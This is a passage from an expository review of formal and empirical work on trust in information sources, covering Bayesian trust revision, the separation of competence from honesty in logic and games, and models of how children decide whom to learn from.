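$$\tau'(x) = \frac{xp+(1-x)(1-p)}{Mp+(1-M)(1-p)}\;\tau(x)$$

The second formula gives more weight to high reliabilities if the trustor already thought the claim probable, and to low ones otherwise. For example, a buyer's trust in an art expert might follow a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 1, which has an average of 0.67. If the buyer gives a painting a 10% chance of being genuine and the expert then calls it genuine, the buyer's belief rises to 0.18 and average trust in the expert falls to 0.55. Once average trust is below 0.5, a positive report lowers belief in the claim.

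A source can be wrong every time without intending to deceive, like the instrument with the swapped scale, and a liar whose own beliefs are false may tell the truth by accident. Both models use a single quantity for reliability, so neither can represent the difference between being wrong and lying. Representing it requires separate parameters for what the source knows and what it intends.

### Why trust is hard to get started

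Merdes and colleagues tested both models in a simulation where one source made ten reports about a single claim, which was either true or false. This extended a simulation of Olsson's model by Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*. One agent used Olsson's model, and another used Bovens and Hartmann's, applied to one report at a time. A third never revised its trust. All three began with trust of about 0.66. A fourth agent, included for comparison, knew the source's true reliability. Merdes and colleagues varied that reliability and the probability that the claim was true, both from 0 to 1, and ran each of the 441 combinations a thousand times. They scored each agent by the squared difference between its final belief and the truth.

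When the agents began with even odds on the claim, the two that revised their trust were hardly more accurate than the one that did not, and they were almost identical to each other. None of the three coped with a source that was wrong more often than right, although Olsson's model can represent such a source.

When the truth is not known, an agent using Olsson's model can judge a source only by whether its reports agree with one another. A source that is always wrong about a claim is as consistent as one that is always right, so the agent can come to trust it more. Suppose a buyer starts with even odds that a painting is genuine and average trust of 0.67 in an expert who is always wrong. The painting is genuine, but the expert twice calls it a fake. The buyer's belief that it is a fake rises to 67% after the first report and 80% after the second, by which point trust in the expert has risen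 to 0.70.

Starting without trust does not solve the problem. In Olsson's model, an average trust of 0.5 makes a source equally likely to affirm or deny a claim whether the claim is true or false, so its reports do not change the trustor's belief. If the trustor also considers the claim equally likely to be true or false, its trust in the source does not change either.

Background knowledge improves an agent's trust more than its beliefs. In a second set of simulations, the agents knew how often claims of this kind were true. When nearly all or nearly none were true, the Olsson agent's trust came close to the source's actual reliability, even for sources that were usually wrong. Its beliefs improved less, and it still made large errors when the source was usually wrong. With very reliable sources, it did worse than the agent with fixed trust, because it relied so heavily on its expectations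 that it nearly ignored the reports. Merdes (2018) concludes in the notes to his simulation code, *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, that revising trust by expectation can beat a fixed guess if the trustor's background knowledge is accurate enough.

Merdes and colleagues also object to how the models process a series of reports. An exact Bayesian calculation uses all the reports together, so their order does not matter. The simulated agents revised belief and trust after each report and then treated the two as unrelated, although the report had just linked them. For example, if Olsson's trustor starts with even odds and average trust of 0.67, and then hears two positive reports and one negative, the exact probability that the claim is true is 0.6. The step-by-step method gives 0.632 if the negative report comes last and 0.625 if it comes earlier.

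A drawback of the exact calculation is that the final belief in the claim depends on the trustor's initial trust and the reports, not on the trust it revises along the way. Merdes and colleagues therefore doubt that this is a way of learning about reliability at all. Their objection is strongest when a source keeps reporting on one claim. If the source reports on several, the trust formed from the first claim affects the trustor's belief in the second, though this helps only if the trustor's beliefs about the first were sound.

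They conclude that neither model solves the problem of getting started. A trustor needs some trust to learn from reports and some knowledge to test that trust, and it can't get either from the reports alone if outcomes are unknown.

Having several sources does not remove the difficulty. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) had thirteen language-model agents answer multiple-choice exam questions and compared ways to infer the right answers and each agent's accuracy without an answer key. Established methods favour agents that agree with one another. But many agents are variants of one base model and make the same mistakes, so these methods ranked the less accurate agents above the more accurate ones. Berti-Equille's method counts agents with the same base model as roughly one vote. It got 71.6% of 160 questions right, against 62.4% for a simple majority vote,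 but on 10,000 questions the gap shrank to 70.7% against 67.4%. Choosing the single agent that did best on just 20 questions with known answers was more accurate than every method of combining answers she tested. A trustor that can check even a few reports may therefore gain more from checking them than from a better method of combining unchecked ones.

### Do people revise belief and trust together?

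In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn, Olsson and colleagues (2018) tested whether people revise their beliefs as the models predict. In the first experiment, 99 people rated from 0 to 10 how convincing they found a claim, then rated it again after learning who had made it. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Some participants were told that a clinical nurse specialist had made the claim, and others that a drug addict had.

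Reliable sources raised the ratings by an average of 1.84 points, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. When Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 people from an online labour market, the changes were +2.23 and −1.73. A randomiser's report should leave belief unchanged or, if there is some chance that the source is reliable, raise it slightly. The falls therefore favour Olsson's model. However, participants rated how convincing the claim was, not how probable. Someone who hears a claim from a drug addict might find it less convincing because it is poorly supported, without thinking it less likely to be true. A drug addict also has an obvious reason to recommend valium, whereas unreliable sources in general may have no such motive for their claims.

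Two further experiments tested how a source's claims affect trust in it. Among 131 people, expected claims raised the source's reliability rating by 0.45 points and unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12. In a repeat with 79 people, expected claims raised the rating by 0.51 points, but the fall of 0.2 after unexpected claims was too small to distinguish from no effect.

In a final experiment, which avoided asking about reliability, 416 people read an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated how convincing they found a second, neutral claim from the same source. They found the second claim 0.64 points more convincing after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. Comparisons with people who saw only the second claim were inconclusive, so the experiment did not establish whether expected claims raised trust, unexpected ones lowered it, or both.

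Bovens and Hartmann's model makes a more distinctive prediction, that trust in the first expert falls and then recovers. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) tested this with 100 people in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*. Participants considered two claims: that the UK stock market would crash within six months, and that Norway's salmon population would grow within five years. For each claim, three experts in turn said they were certain it would happen. After each report, participants rated the claim and every expert who had spoken so far.

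As the model predicts, trust in the first economist fell after the first crash forecast and recovered as others agreed. By the end, participants rated the first economist about the same as the later ones, even though the first economist had said nothing more. Trust in the first biologist, whose forecast was unsurprising, hardly changed. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found the same fall and recovery in two more experiments with 100 people each.

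The model predicts the size of the changes less well than their direction. In the 2018 experiment, average belief in a crash rose from 0.29 to 0.65 after three reports. The model predicts a rise to 0.97 for a trustor that starts at 0.29, has the participants' average initial trust of 0.64 in each economist, and expects an unreliable economist to say yes half the time. Madsen and colleagues did not ask participants how they thought an unreliable economist would answer, so they could test only the direction of the changes. Participants may also have doubted that the three economists were independent.

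People did take dependence into account when they learned of it. In the 2018 experiment, Madsen and colleagues told participants that all three economists had studied at the same school and followed the same theories. Belief in a crash fell from 0.65 to 0.32 if the school had a bad reputation, and to 0.55 even if it had a good one. In the second of the 2020 experiments, participants learned whether the experts had attended the same school, but not how good the schools were. Belief and trust fell among those told of a shared school but did not clearly fall among the others. The difference between the two groups was clear for the salmon forecast but not for the crash.

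These experiments do not separate competence from honesty either. Madsen and colleagues defined reliability for their participants as having relevant information and being willing to say what one believes. A lower rating could therefore mean that participants thought an economist was ignorant, dishonest or both.

### When the trustor is the one who is wrong

When the trustor's own beliefs are false, belief-based trust in an accurate source falls. Suppose an expert who is always right examines three paintings and calls each of them genuine, but the buyer had given each only a 10% chance. In Olsson's model, the buyer's average trust in the expert falls from 0.67 to 0.55 after the first report and to 0.45 after the second. The third report then lowers the buyer's belief that the third painting is genuine from 10% to 8%, because the buyer now considers the expert slightly less reliable than a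 coin toss. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, with initial trust of 0.6, the third report would still raise that belief, but only to 11%.

This can make disagreements among many trustors permanent. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents that used Olsson's model and had no motive except to be right. The agents received evidence that was right 66% of the time and told their neighbours their conclusions. Communication often led the agents to agree on the truth, but in some runs they split into two camps with opposite beliefs, and each camp could take the other's reports as evidence for its own view.

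*Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) compared agents that revised their trust with agents whose trust stayed fixed at 0.66. The two kinds were about equally accurate. Without communication, some groups that revised their trust split into members firmly convinced of opposite answers, while groups with fixed trust did not. Communication made such splits more common among both kinds, especially in larger networks. Better evidence from the world made them rarer.

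Von Sydow and colleagues point out that an isolated agent with fixed trust above 0.5 will eventually reach the truth if its source is right more than half the time, but will reach a false belief if the source is usually wrong. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the trustor revises its trust but in effect never lets it fall below 0.5. It therefore never treats a report as evidence against what it claims, and cannot learn from a source that is systematically wrong. Merdes and colleagues note that if such sources are rare, assuming that a source is not one of them may make a trustor's beliefs more accurate overall.

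## Competence and honesty as separate properties

A source first forms a belief and then makes a report. Competence is the tendency of the source's beliefs on a matter to be true, and honesty is its tendency to report what it believes. A single figure for reliability covers both steps.

Suppose tomorrow will be hot. Forecaster B can then end up in any of four positions.

| B believes | B reports | What has happened | Report |
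|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Hot | B is right and says so | True |
| Cool | Cool | B makes an honest mistake | False |
| Hot | Cool | B lies | False |
| Cool | Hot | B lies, but its belief is false | True |

The last case arises if B's owner also sells power a day ahead and profits when customers prepare for heat that never comes. B expects a cool day but forecasts a hot one. If B's model is wrong and the day turns out hot, the warehouse has the power it needs because B lied, and a trustor that checks forecasts only against the actual temperature will count this one as a success.

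A source's competence varies with the subject, while its honesty varies with the listener and with what the source stands to gain. A forecasting agent may predict temperature well and wind poorly. It may also be honest with customers who pay for accuracy and dishonest with its owner's rivals.

A report that contradicts the source's belief is a lie only if the source intends the listener to believe it. If a software fault swaps "hot" and "cool" just before A sends its forecasts, A's reports contradict its beliefs, but A is not trying to deceive anyone. The table also assumes that the source has a belief, but a source indifferent to the truth may answer without one.

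### Demolombe's six properties

The computer scientist Robert Demolombe distinguished six properties that a trustor may expect of a source. *Arguing about Trust in Information Sources* (Amgoud and Demolombe, 2014) defines them in modal logic, here meaning ordinary logic with added symbols for what agents believe and say. Let i be the trustor, j the source and φ (phi) a claim, such as "tomorrow will be hot". Bel<sub>i</sub>φ means i believes φ, and Inf<sub>j,i</sub>φ means j has informed i that φ. The arrow means "if … then".

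| Property | What it means for i to trust j in this respect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Bel<sub>i</sub>(Inf<sub>j,i</sub>φ → Bel<sub>j</sub>φ) | If j forecasts heat, j expects heat |
| Competence | Bel<sub>i</sub>(Bel<sub>j</sub>φ → φ) | If j expects heat, it will be hot |
| Validity | Bel<sub>i</sub>(Inf<sub>j,i</sub>φ → φ) | If j forecasts heat, it will be hot |
| Cooperativity | Bel<sub>i</sub>(Bel<sub>j</sub>φ → Inf<sub>j,i</sub>φ) | If j expects heat, j forecasts it |
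| Vigilance | Bel<sub>i</sub>(φ → Bel<sub>j</sub>φ) | If it will be hot, j expects heat |
| Completeness | Bel<sub>i</sub>(φ → Inf<sub>j,i</sub>φ) | If it will be hot, j forecasts heat |

Trust in sincerity and trust in competence together yield trust in validity:

1. The trustor believes that if j reports φ, then j believes φ (sincerity).
2. It believes that if j believes φ, then φ is true (competence).
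3. The logic assumes that agents believe every logical truth. One such truth is that if a first statement implies a second, and the second implies a third, then the first implies the third.
4. The logic also assumes that agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs. The trustor therefore believes that if j reports φ, then φ is true (validity).

When a trustor receives a report, it can conclude φ, provided that it knows it has received the report. *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources* (Amgoud and Demolombe, 2014) adds this condition as an axiom, which amounts to assuming a perfect communication channel. The trustor then believes φ, but φ may be false if the trust is misplaced.

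The reverse does not hold. A patient may think a doctor neither sincere nor competent but still trust the doctor's diagnosis, because the doctor is only passing on the diagnosis of a sincere and competent assistant. A lie that happens to be true is another counterexample. If B always expects the wrong weather and always reports the opposite of what it expects, every report is true, although B is neither competent nor sincere.

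A trustor that trusts only a source's sincerity can infer that the source believes its report, but not that the report is true. The trustor can infer nothing from the report if it trusts only the source's competence. Amgoud and Demolombe give the example of a patient who trusts a doctor's ability to diagnose cancer but suspects that the doctor would hide bad news. If the doctor says there is no cancer, the patient does not believe it.

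The last three properties in the table reverse the implications of the first three. They are needed because an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. A forecaster that never expects heat therefore passes the test for competence about heat, and one that never speaks passes the test for sincerity. Vigilance and cooperativity exclude these cases, and together they imply completeness, which lets a trustor learn from silence. If residents trust their caretaker to report every broken lift, they can infer that the lift works when they hear nothing. If the lift is in fact broken, the caretaker either did not notice the fault or noticed it and kept quiet.

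Trust in sincerity also differs from trust in reliability when reports conflict. In Leturc and Bonnet's (2018) *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, a trustor can trust the sincerity of two sources that contradict each other, since one may be mistaken, but cannot trust the sincerity of one source about both a claim and its opposite. This restriction suits a witness who tells two conflicting stories in one interview, but it is too strict for a careful art expert who changes a verdict after seeing an X-ray. To accommodate the expert, the logic would need to record when the source made each report.

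### Degrees of sincerity and competence

These definitions are all or nothing, and few sources are always sincere. Amgoud and Demolombe describe two ways of grading trust, which they credit to earlier work by Demolombe, and combine them in one formula:

$$\mathrm{Bel}_i^{\,g}\,(\mathrm{Inf}_{j,i}\varphi \Rightarrow^{h} \mathrm{Bel}_j\varphi)$$

Here g is the strength of the trustor's belief, and h is how regularly the source believes what it reports. A trustor that has studied B for a year may firmly believe that B often lies (high g, low h). One that has read a single good review may weakly believe that B is nearly always honest (low g, high h). The beta model similarly distinguishes the width of the curve from its average.

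The levels need not be numbers, so the logic has to combine them by comparison. Let h<sub>1</sub> be how regularly the source believes what it reports, and k<sub>1</sub> how regularly such reports are true. Let h<sub>2</sub> be how regularly it reports what it does not believe, and k<sub>2</sub> how regularly those reports are true. Under Amgoud and Demolombe's rule, the regularity of true reports is the larger of min(h<sub>1</sub>, k<sub>1</sub>) and min(h<sub>2</sub>, k<sub>2</sub>). If the levels were probabilities, the probability of a true report would be h<sub>1</sub>k<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>k<sub>2</sub>.

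If the four values are 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the rule gives 0.8 and the probability is 0.74. Raising k<sub>1</sub> from 0.9 to 1 increases the probability to 0.82 but leaves the rule's result at 0.8. The rule is useful when a trustor can only rank sources as more or less sincere, but a trustor that has frequencies should use the probabilities. Doneda et al. (2025) go further with a logic of trust and distrust in which agents can make graded claims and information arrives only with some probability.

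### Cases that strain the definitions

An expert who works for a painting's seller may come to believe, wrongly, that the painting is genuine. By the definitions, this is purely a failure of competence, since the expert reports what he believes. Yet his errors look like a liar's, because they all favour the seller. Punishing lies would not help, but paying the expert the same fee whatever his verdict might make his beliefs more accurate. Incentives can therefore affect competence as well as honesty.

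Misleading truths are harder to classify. Suppose the seller tells a buyer that two leading experts have examined the painting but doesn't mention that both called it a fake. The statement is true and the seller believes it, so it satisfies the formulas for sincerity, competence and validity. The buyer concludes that the painting is genuine, which the seller neither said nor believes.

In Demolombe's scheme, the closest fault is a lack of cooperativity, because the seller knew the experts' verdicts and withheld them. But a seller who doesn't mention the weather is also uncooperative in this sense. Withholding the verdicts is dishonest because the seller intends the buyer to reach a false conclusion. The definition of honesty could be widened to cover everything a source wants its listener to infer, but the trustor would then have to work out what the source intended as well as what it believed.

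Self-deception is hard to describe in terms of belief. If a seller has persuaded himself that a doubtful painting is genuine, he is sincere when he says so, and his fault is incompetence. If part of him still knows better, he seems to believe both that it is genuine and that it is not. Demolombe's logic rules this out, because one of its axioms forbids an agent from believing both a claim and its negation.

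A program can hold two conflicting estimates. Suppose A's owner also runs warehouses, and A uses an estimate of 35°C to buy power for them while a separate module sends customers a forecast of 22°C. If a program's belief is the estimate it would use for its own choices, A expects 35°C and its report is dishonest. Under this definition, it is unclear what A believes if it uses each estimate for some of its own choices.

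### When the cause of failure changes a decision

The economist Oliver Williamson argued that the concept of trust adds nothing to the calculation of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that the word "trust" would be redundant if it meant only a subjective probability. In their theory, the probability follows from beliefs that the other agent is competent, intends to do the task, will not change its mind and is confident that it can succeed. These beliefs explain which information is relevant. In their example, a worried father has reason to ask about a young man's character, but not about the colour of his car.

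Nygren (2015), in *Trust Logics and Their Horn Fragments*, groups the positive evaluations in the theory under two headings, competence and willingness. Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, in *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, put both into modal logic, together with the agent's opportunity to do the task. Castelfranchi and Falcone's numerical version is

$$\text{degree of trust} = \text{opportunity} \times \text{ability} \times \text{intention} \times \text{persistence}$$

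Each factor is the trustor's degree of belief that the condition holds. Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful, since an agent that finds a task hard is more likely to give up. An agent with an ability of 0.7 and an agent with an intention of 0.7 get the same score if their other factors are all 1, but training could help the first agent, while a better incentive could help the second.

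A defender of plain probability can reply that the cause of failure matters only if it changes a prediction or a decision. The warehouse example can test this. Hot and cool days are again equally common, extra power costs €100, and 70% of each forecaster's reports are true. A is honest but has a poor model and errs equally often on hot and cool days. B has a perfect model, but its owner profits from selling power, so B forecasts heat on 60% of cool days.

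If running short on a hot day costs €200, the program should buy power whenever the forecaster it uses predicts heat. Its average cost is then €80 a day with either forecaster, so the cause of the errors makes no difference.

If running short costs €2,000, as in the vaccine warehouse, the dishonest source B is more useful than the incompetent source A, although both are right equally often. When A forecasts cool weather, there is still a 30% chance of heat, so not buying power carries an expected loss of €600. The program should therefore ignore A and buy power every day, at €100 a day. B has no reason to lie by forecasting cool weather, and its cool forecasts are always true. The program can safely skip buying on those days, which again brings its average cost to €80.

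A program that counted hot and cool forecasts separately could detect this without any notion of honesty, but it would need a long record, and its counts would become misleading once B's incentives changed. If B's owner left the power business, B would have no reason to lie and all its reports could be true, while A's would still be right 70% of the time. A large enough fine for false heat forecasts would also stop B's lies, but it would not improve A's model. The cause of failure therefore changes predictions and decisions, though not for every trustor.

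### Competence and integrity in actions

When a trustor relies on an agent's actions instead of its reports, the agent first decides whether to keep its commitment, which depends on its integrity, and then tries to carry out that decision, which depends on its competence. *A Framework for Decomposing Reputation in MAS into Competence and Integrity* (Smith and desJardins, 2005) defines competence as the probability of successfully carrying out an intended action. It models integrity as a commitment to reputation, represented by γ (gamma), the agent's estimate of the probability that another round will follow the current one.

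They tested the idea in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A random multiplier, usually small but occasionally large, scales the payoffs in each round. A player can therefore cooperate while little is at stake and cheat when a round is valuable.

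A simplified calculation, which assumes that one defection permanently ends cooperation, shows how γ affects behaviour. A player that defects against a cooperator gains 2 points times the multiplier, then loses an average of 2 points in every later round. With γ at 0.9, the player expects nine more rounds, so defection is worthwhile only if the multiplier exceeds 9, which happens about once in 8,000 rounds. With γ at 0.8, the player expects four more rounds, so the multiplier only has to exceed 4, which happens about once in 55 rounds.

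Smith and desJardins compared six strategies. One always cooperated, one always defected, and a third, tit-for-tat, cooperated first and then copied the opponent's last move. Each of the other three used both players' competence and a different γ (the player's own, the opponent's, or the lower of the two). Each strategy started with 50 players, and in each of 1,000 generations, players with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce.

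| γ | Competence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | Players that always defected died out; no other strategy had an advantage |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | The two strategies that used the player's own γ eliminated all the others |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Tit-for-tat won; the same two strategies survived in small numbers |

Smith and desJardins gave the players correct values for competence and γ, so the runs test how useful this knowledge is, not whether an agent could acquire it. Smith and desJardins later had agents learn about their opponents during play, in *Learning to trust in the competence and commitment of agents* (2009).

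Smith and desJardins attribute tit-for-tat's success to their model's faulty assumption that a player who suffers a defection will defect for the rest of the game. At a competence of 0.8, at least one of the two players fails to do what it intended in 36% of rounds. If every accident ended cooperation, there would be little point in cooperating. But tit-for-tat cooperates again as soon as its opponent does. The result is evidence against the assumption, but it does not show that separating competence from integrity is a mistake.

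### Ability, benevolence and integrity

A player with a high γ keeps its commitments because it benefits from doing so, which most people would call prudence. In 1995, the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed dividing trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the trustor) and integrity. Following this scheme, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, define integrity as the trustor's perception that the other party adheres to principles the trustor finds acceptable. A player that cooperates only while the game is likely to continue might not meet this definition, however high its γ.

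Ability corresponds roughly to competence, but integrity is broader than honesty because it includes keeping promises and treating people fairly. Integrity also depends on the trustor's own principles, whereas honesty depends only on whether the source reports what it believes. According to Leturc and Bonnet, however, Demolombe uses "honesty" for an agent's obedience to norms, which is closer to integrity, and "sincerity" for saying what one believes.

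Benevolence can conflict with honesty. A doctor who hides a cancer diagnosis out of kindness is benevolent but dishonest, and a rival who wishes the trustor ill may still tell the truth. Goodwill makes an agent less likely to lie for selfish gain but can make it more likely to lie to comfort the trustor.

### How people respond to each kind of failure

Kim and colleagues tested whether people react differently to failures of competence and failures of honesty. They asked 200 students to act as managers and watch a job interview with a tax accountant. The interviewer mentioned that the accountant had been accused of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. Some participants heard that she had not known the tax rules, and others heard that she had done it on purpose. The accountant then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility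 and blamed office politics.

An apology generally worked better than a denial when the job applicant was accused of ignorance, but a denial worked better when she was accused of intent. This pattern appeared in participants' ratings of her integrity, their willingness to hire her and the responsibilities they would give her, but not in their ratings of her competence. It also appeared in a second experiment with 444 students, who also learned whether an official investigation had found her guilty or innocent. Fuoli et al. note that experiments on trust between people have consistently found this pattern.

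Kim and colleagues explain the difference by what people infer from a single act. People take one home run as proof of skill, because only a skilled batter can hit one, and later failures hardly change that judgement. They also see anyone who embezzles once as dishonest, since an honest person would not do it, even if that person behaves well afterwards. Someone who apologises for ignorance is therefore admitting a forgivable fault and promising to improve, while someone who apologises for fraud is confirming that they are dishonest.

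Bayes' rule can justify the second half of this reasoning. Suppose honest sources lie in 1% of their reports and dishonest ones in 30%. One lie multiplies the odds that a source is dishonest by 30, but one honest report multiplies the odds that it is honest by only 1.4. Whether the first half is justified depends on the task. A home run is good evidence of skill because a poor batter is unlikely to hit one by luck, but anyone can guess tomorrow's weather correctly half the time. With the figures used earlier for good and poor forecasters, it took four correct forecasts to outweigh one error, so a program that copied the human rule would be too lenient towards bad forecasters.

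Amgoud and Demolombe's system treats evidence of dishonesty and evidence of incompetence alike. One known lie about taxes is an argument against trusting the source's sincerity about the weather, and one false belief about taxes is an argument against trusting its competence on that subject. The first inference is often reasonable, since someone who lies about one matter may lie about another. The second is much weaker, because knowing little about taxes has no bearing on how well someone forecasts the weather.

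People's reactions can also reward lying. When the investigation found the accountant guilty of deliberate fraud, participants rated her about as highly on most measures if she had falsely denied it as if she had apologised. A guilty person in her position would therefore lose little by lying, and might gain a lot if the truth never came out. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found in two experiments that refusing to confirm or deny an accusation was a poor response, whether the accusation was of incompetence or dishonesty. The paper argues that this response neither rejects guilt nor promises improvement.

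Participants did not judge competence and integrity separately. In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues had 71 students rate the accountant just before and just after the accusation. Accusing her of either ignorance or fraud lowered ratings of both her competence and her integrity. Kim and colleagues suggest that stopping the video at that point may have left participants wondering what else was wrong with her. But deliberately understating a client's gains is not evidence of poor skill, and may well require a good knowledge of the tax rules.

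## Models that estimate competence and honesty together

A false report can count against a source's competence, its honesty or both. To decide how much to blame each, a trustor must calculate how probable the report would be from an informed and honest source, an informed and dishonest one, and an ignorant one. Two models include this full calculation, one from research on how young children choose whom to learn from and the other from work on finding the right answer when websites disagree.

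### Knowledge and helpfulness

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, model a child who hears an adult name an object. From one word the child may have to infer the object's correct label (s), whether the adult knows it (k), and whether the adult is trying to help (h). In the model, k is 1 for a knowledgeable source and 0 for an ignorant one, while h is 1 for a helpful source and −1 for one that tries to mislead. If ℓ is the label the child hears, Bayes' rule gives

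$$P(s,k,h \mid \ell) \propto P(\ell \mid s,k,h)\,P(s)\,P(k)\,P(h)$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying separate priors for k and h assumes that, before hearing anything, the child sees no connection between how much people know and how helpful they are.

The child cannot observe what the source believes, so the model adds up the probabilities for every belief b that the source might hold:

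$$P(\ell \mid s,k,h) = \sum_b P(\ell \mid b,h)\,P(b \mid k,s)$$

Knowledge governs the belief. A knowledgeable source always believes the correct label, and an ignorant one believes a label picked at random from the n possible ones:

$$P(b \mid k,s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k=1 \text{ and } b=s \\ 0 & \text{if } k=1 \text{ and } b\neq s \\ 1/n & \text{if } k=0 \end{cases}$$

Helpfulness governs the report:

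$$P(\ell \mid b,h) \propto P(b \mid \ell,h)^{h}$$

The right side contains the probability that a child who hears ℓ will come to share the source's belief b. A helpful source favours labels that make this probable. For an unhelpful source, the exponent of −1 inverts the probability, so the source favours labels that make a shared belief improbable. The definition is circular because the source's choice and the child's inference depend on each other. Shafto and colleagues solve it numerically, repeating the calculation until the two are consistent.

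Helpfulness in this sense is slightly different from honesty. The seller who mentions that two experts examined a painting, but not their verdicts, is sincere by Demolombe's formula but unhelpful by this definition, because he chose a statement that would keep the buyer from sharing his belief. When a source can only pick one label from a list, being helpful is the same as reporting what one believes.

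### A case with four labels

*Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust* (Eaves and Shafto, 2016) uses a simpler rule for reports. A helpful source always gives the label it believes, and an unhelpful one picks at random from the others. For example, if the possible labels are A to D and a source correctly believes the label is A, it says A if it is helpful and picks at random from B, C and D if it is unhelpful.

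| Source | Probability of saying A | Probability of saying B (or C, or D) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and helpful | 1 | 0 |
| Knowledgeable and unhelpful | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ignorant and helpful | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Ignorant and unhelpful | 1/4 | 1/4 |

An ignorant, unhelpful source believes a wrong label three times in four. When it does, it has a one in three chance of choosing the correct label, A, while trying to mislead, so it chooses A a quarter of the time overall. Ignorant sources therefore give the correct label equally often whatever their intentions, and the child cannot learn from their labels whether they mean well.

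Now suppose the child knows that A is correct, gives the source a 60% chance of being knowledgeable and a 60% chance of being helpful, and hears it say B. The source may be knowledgeable and unhelpful, which has a prior probability of 0.24 and produces B a third of the time, giving a joint probability of 0.08. Or it may be ignorant, which has a prior probability of 0.4 and produces B a quarter of the time, giving a joint probability of 0.10. The probability that the source is knowledgeable falls to 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. The source can be helpful only if it is ignorant, so the probability that it is helpful falls further, to 0.06/0.18, or 0.33.

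If both traits stay fixed, further errors have opposite effects on the two estimates.

| Wrong labels in a row | Probability that the source is knowledgeable | Probability that it is helpful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

An ignorant source that guesses will be right a quarter of the time, so ten errors in a row are improbable. A source that avoids the correct label so consistently almost has to know it. In the full model, a source's knowledge and helpfulness can vary between reports around a stable tendency. This changes the figures, but Eaves and Shafto still conclude that a source that repeatedly mislabels common objects is probably knowledgeable and deceptive.

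If the child does not know the correct label, a single report of A raises the child's probability that A is correct from 0.25 to 0.46. The report does not change the child's belief about the source, because each kind of source would say A a quarter of the time, averaged over the four labels that might be correct.

### How well the model fits children's choices

Shafto and colleagues compared the model's predictions with four-year-olds' choices in four published experiments. In one, two people named familiar objects such as a ball, and children then chose which of them to ask about a new object. Children strongly preferred someone who had always been right to someone who had always been wrong, but had little or no preference between someone right 75% of the time and someone right 25% of the time. In another, children preferred their preschool teacher to a stranger until the teacher misnamed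 familiar objects and the stranger named them correctly.

In a third experiment, children could not check the answers. Three people agreed on which object a new word referred to, and a fourth disagreed. Children sided with the majority, and afterwards slightly preferred to learn new words from one of its members rather than from the dissenter. In the last experiment, a puppet looked under two cups and pointed to the one that supposedly hid a sweet. At first all the children chose that cup. After an experimenter warned them that the puppet always lied, about 77% chose the other cup.

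The model reproduced the pattern of results in all four experiments. Shafto and colleagues tried different priors in steps of 0.1 and got the best fit with 0.6 for both knowledge and helpfulness, a mild expectation that people are informed and well-meaning. The correlation between predictions and choices was 0.82. However, they fitted these priors using only the first and third experiments. They set both priors to 0.95 for the teacher, and set knowledge to 0.9 and helpfulness to 0.1 for the lying puppet. Under the simplified rules, the puppet's priors imply an 86% chance that the sweet is under the other cup. The puppet experiment therefore tests whether children can use a warning, but it is weak evidence for the fitted prior of 0.6.

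Shafto and colleagues argue that a model with only one of the two traits cannot explain the results, but they give no figures for how poorly such models fit. In the puppet experiment, a child who considered only knowledge would have no reason to prefer the other cup, because an ignorant source at worst guesses. A model with only helpfulness would have to treat every wrong label as deliberate.

### What changes between the ages of three and four

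Three-year-olds kept choosing the cup that the puppet pointed to even after the warning. Shafto and colleagues attribute this to a stronger expectation that people are helpful. For this age group, the best-fitting prior for helpfulness was 0.9, with a strength of 3 instead of 1. Strength is roughly the number of past experiences the prior is worth, so a warning changes a stronger prior less.

This fit could not have supported any other explanation, because Shafto and colleagues varied only the prior for helpfulness and kept the prior for knowledge at the value they had found for four-year-olds. They acknowledge that three-year-olds may simply not have understood the word "liar", but they support their explanation with an experiment that did not depend on the word. Four-year-olds preferred someone who had named objects correctly to someone who had only drawn attention to them, whereas three-year-olds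 did not distinguish between the two, as if they assumed that both would be helpful.

Eaves and Shafto let both traits vary and covered a much wider range of ages, using 24 groups of participants from 11 studies, from eight-month-old infants to adults. For each group, they tried 4,000 random combinations of four parameters (the average and strength of the prior for each trait) and kept the five that fitted best. Between 18 months and five and a half years, the expectation of helpfulness fell from near certainty towards an even chance and became easier to revise, but the expectation of knowledge did not change markedly.

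The model has four parameters for each group, so a good fit to any one result is unremarkable, and the evidence for the model is the trend across ages. The choice of studies may have affected that trend, because Eaves and Shafto left out many experiments that would have required extending the model, including the one with the lying puppet. The model is also more sensitive to helpfulness than to knowledge. With four possible labels and even odds on the other trait, a helpful source is right five times as often as an unhelpful one, but a knowledgeable source only twice as often as an ignorant one. Any change in how quickly children react to errors is therefore likely to appear in the fit as a change in how helpful they expect sources to be.

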